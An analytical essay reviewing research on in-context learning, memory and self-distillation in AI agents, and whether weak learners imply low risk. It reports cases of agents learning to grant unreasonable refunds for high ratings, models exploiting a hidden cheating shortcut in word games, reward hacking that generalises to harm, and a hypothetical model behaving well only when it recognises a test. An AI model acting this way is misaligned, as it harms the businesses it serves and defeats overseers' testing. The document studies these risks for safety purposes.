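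Learning was uneven across the tasks. Given its full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved clearly at forecasting sales and tracking radio signals, but hardly at all in software, disease studies or poker. In *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), one model lowered a sales forecast that it thought was too high, then decided the new one was too low and returned to the original instead of choosing a number in between. Another had useful notes about a disease study but wrongly decided that they applied to a different study.

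A gain of 25% on these tasks is not negligible, but it would probably be lower for ordinary work, because Asawa and colleagues chose tasks where a new model would lack essential information. The results also come from models released before the large rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Running Claude Fable 5.2 on the same series, with and without its memory, would help explain that rise. If it scored much higher than the earlier models from a fresh start but still gained only about 25% from experience, the progress would mainly be in what models can do before learning in use. A much larger gain from experience would be evidence that outer training has made models better learners.

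## Whether weak inner learners would mean low risk

Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, and learning in context is therefore weak, the risk isn't necessarily low. It depends on what else the system can do, what it is trying to do, and what happens to the lessons it learns.

### Why forgetting is reassuring

An agent that finds a way to cheat on Monday but starts Tuesday with an empty context has to find it again. It can't practise for a month, or develop a plan over many sessions while behaving well in each of them. If a million copies each learn something troubling, they can't combine what they learned.

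Meanwhile, the weights, which on this view hold nearly all of the system's ability, stay the same. Developers can test them for months before release and retrain them if they find a fault. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, points out that praising a chatbot doesn't change its weights, and that this is good for now. If every user reaction changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its training.

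However, a system can store information that its network doesn't retain. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights stored short rules for responding to particular customer behaviors, based on feedback from earlier attempts. Their success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of agents without the feedback when both used Mistral Large, and 1.6 times when both used Claude Sonnet 5. The rules were still useful when given to a different model. The agents encountered each task four times, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would help with new kinds of task.

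People can at least read, edit or delete a store of written rules, which they can't easily do with weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) agrees that text is unusually easy to inspect, but adds that developers also need to test how the system behaves. A rule that looks sensible may still have bad effects.

### A little learning on top of capable weights

A system whose weights already make it almost able to do something dangerous may need to learn only a little more to do it. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the system gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the project in about 11% of attempts. If notes on its earlier mistakes raise the success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the project in about 60% of attempts, though no step requires it to learn anything very new.

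Learning in context can also make a system behave worse without making it more capable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent with fixed weights and a memory of earlier conversations and the ratings it had received. They ran it for 100 rounds and checked its safety on ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. They found in the logs that after round 50 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, at the company's expense.

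Even a weak learner could go wrong like this, because the agent only had to connect refunds with ratings. A better learner might have realised that one happy customer was poor evidence for a general policy.

This was a small simulation, so the exact timing means little. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with histories of past actions and feedback. Without the histories, none of the models acted unsafely, but with them the models did so about 72% of the time on average. Telling the models to treat their memories only as references and decide independently lowered this to 51%. The researchers wrote the histories, so these rates don't measure how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

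It is also unclear how much the ratings mattered. Kwon and colleagues found that language models often copy earlier attempts regardless of the rewards shown beside them, and these models may have done the same. Repeating the experiment with the ratings flipped would help settle this.

Plain copying is a less likely explanation for the results in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). Models played ten word games in a row, with a memory of all the earlier games and access to a hidden shortcut that amounted to cheating. They often won and lost several games before they first used the shortcut, so at that point they had no earlier cheating to copy. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This may be partly because some models were more inclined to cheat from the start. Two of the five models considered for the experiment never cheated in this game.

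The best reply is that developers can test the whole system, including its memory. If in-context learning is weak, it should add little to what the weights can do, and developers can allow a safety margin for it. They can also clear the memory if something goes wrong. But the service agent would have passed a test at round 50 and failed one at round 60, and developers can't foresee every experience that users will give an agent. The reply is therefore more convincing for a system that starts fresh each day than for one that keeps its memory for months.

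### Unwanted aims from outer training

Weak in-context learning offers little protection if outer training has already given a network the wrong aim, as it did with the network that seeks green things instead of exits.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a case where outer training made a model behave worse in context. They trained small language models to improve a program over several attempts, showing them one failed test after each attempt. They then swapped the expected answers of some tests, so that a model with a correct program could pass those tests only by making the program wrong.

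All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over successive attempts. Training made the problem much worse. Qwen3 8B made 229 harmful changes in response to the feedback before training and 855 afterwards. The trained model also solved more problems when the tests were correct (57% compared with 47%), so it had more correct programs to spoil, but that difference is far too small to explain the increase. Training had apparently taught it to rely too heavily on tests.

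Relying too heavily on tests is a bad habit that may not reflect an aim. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit loopholes in low-stakes tasks. The models then exploited new kinds of loophole and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways.

An optimist can reply that these faults are in the weights, where developers can correct them. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training data, the number of harmful changes fell from 855 to 85. The model's accuracy on problems with wrong tests then rose by 2.8 percentage points over successive attempts, instead of falling by 5.6. It did slightly worse on a separate set of programming problems, perhaps because it had become more cautious about accepting feedback.

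This is good evidence that developers can correct a fault once they know about it. Chen and colleagues knew what to look for because they had inserted the wrong tests themselves. A model that pursued a different aim but behaved well whenever it recognised a test would be much harder to correct. Weak in-context learning would limit how much more capable such a model became after release, but it would not help developers discover the aim.

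### Training the lessons into the weights

The argument also assumes that what a network learns in its context stays there, but developers can use it to train the weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used one such method, self-distillation, to teach a language model new skills and facts.

The method uses one model in two roles. The teacher has a question and a demonstration of a good answer in its context, while the student has only the question. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns its own probability to each token the student could have written at each point. Gradient descent then changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The basic loss is

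$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the demonstration and $y$ the student's answer. The loss is zero when student and teacher give every answer the same probability. Suppose the answer is a choice between two software tools, and the student picks the right one 20% of the time while the teacher picks it 90% of the time. The loss is then about 1.36. If training raises the student's figure to 80%, the loss falls to about 0.04. Shenfeld and colleagues actually got the best results from a variant that swaps the two distributions.

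After training, the model can give better answers without the demonstration. Ordinary fine-tuning also uses demonstrations, but trains the model to copy them word for word, which changes the model more than necessary and can damage its other abilities. In self-distillation, the teacher answers in the model's own style, so the student needs to change less.

The next table shows the results for a model with 7 billion weights, which learned each skill separately. The last two columns give its average score on six tests of older abilities. Before training, that average was 65.5.

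| New skill | Score before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older abilities, ordinary fine-tuning | Older abilities, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught every skill better and did far less damage. It also let a single model learn the three skills one after another and keep all of them, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning the model lost much of each skill when it started on the next.

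The method also worked for facts. Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. The trained model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly without any articles in its context. The original model scored 91% when it had the right article in its context.

Some forgetting remains, and the averages partly hide it. After the science training, the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it much further, to 35.3, but a developer concerned with safety might still care more about the smaller drop than about the average. None of the six tests measured whether the model still refused harmful requests.

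Self-distillation can also have side effects that are harder to notice. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a model with the full solution to a maths problem in its context wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per answer, compared with 183 without it. A student trained to match this teacher expressed less doubt even though it had no solution in its context. On one set of competition problems, its performance fell by about 40%.

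### What self-distillation does to the argument

Premises 1 to 3 could remain true of each context while the system kept improving. The teacher has to use a demonstration only long enough to guide one update, so a short memory hardly matters. If each update adds a little and later ones don't erase it, a weak learner can improve the system a lot over many updates. On Pope's account, human culture had a similar effect by preserving knowledge that used to be lost when people died.

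Weak in-context learning would still slow this process down. Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on science questions when the model had 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning in context. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) also found that small models were inadequate teachers. But a model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards, so many models are probably already good enough for self-distillation.

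In these experiments, the researchers chose every demonstration, so nearly all of the improvement still came from training that developers directed (premise 4). It is less clear that premise 4 holds when a model learns from what its users write, even if developers choose the training method. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) replaces the demonstration with a user's next message. If the user complains about an answer, the model works out how it would have replied had it known about the complaint, and its weights change to make that reply more likely.

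It is hard to decide which of those lessons to keep. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a message may justify several changes that apply in different circumstances, or give no reliable reason for any lasting change. If a company had trained its service agent on customers' ratings in this way, the rule about refunds could have entered the weights, and clearing the memory would no longer have removed it.

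Developers can respond that they decide when to update the weights, and that they can test each new version and revert if necessary. They can also use self-distillation to make a model safer. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher's context encourages it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, and the student learns to do the same without that context.

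This response is strong if updates are occasional but weak if they are constant. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change. With separate versions for millions of users, developers could not test each one as thoroughly as they now test a major release.

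### Pope and Byrnes on learning loops

Pope and Byrnes both think AI systems might drive their own learning, but they disagree about how well people could keep it safe. Pope considers it risky for AI systems to keep refining their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data and strange feedback loops could lead them away from human values. But he thinks people can manage the risk. In his view, training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations, so the main effects should be predictable.

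He also argues that researchers can study such loops in current systems and correct problems as they arise. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. To check this, he suggests choosing one of each and testing whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He is less confident about long-term, indirect effects, such as those of training future models on the output of current ones.

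Byrnes expects alignment to fail when an AI that keeps changing its weights learns in an open-ended way with little supervision. An AI that developed a new field by itself would have ideas and options that nobody had considered when training it.

There is good reason to expect its abilities to hold up better than its aims. If it designs a bridge badly, the bridge falls down and it can learn from the mistake, but nothing necessarily corrects it when it starts to care about the wrong thing. Feedback can even make the problem worse, as the service agent's high rating did.

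Shao and colleagues' experiments on self-training partly support both men. The researchers tested models that had changed their own weights by setting themselves tasks and solving them. All of these models became less safe, in some cases even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Pope's rule about similar behaviour in similar situations would not have predicted this. Additional safety training raised one model's score on a safety test only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

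However, the decline was gradual. The researchers measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of self-training, and developers could have used the same measurements to stop early. This is the kind of study Pope recommends, and it worked on existing models. The service agent is a worse sign for his approach, because its behaviour changed abruptly after one incident.

Much therefore depends on how far a system can change between tests and whether the tests would detect the change. Pope's approach suits a series of training runs that people start, examine and stop. Byrnes worries about a system that learns for months while doing work that few people can follow.
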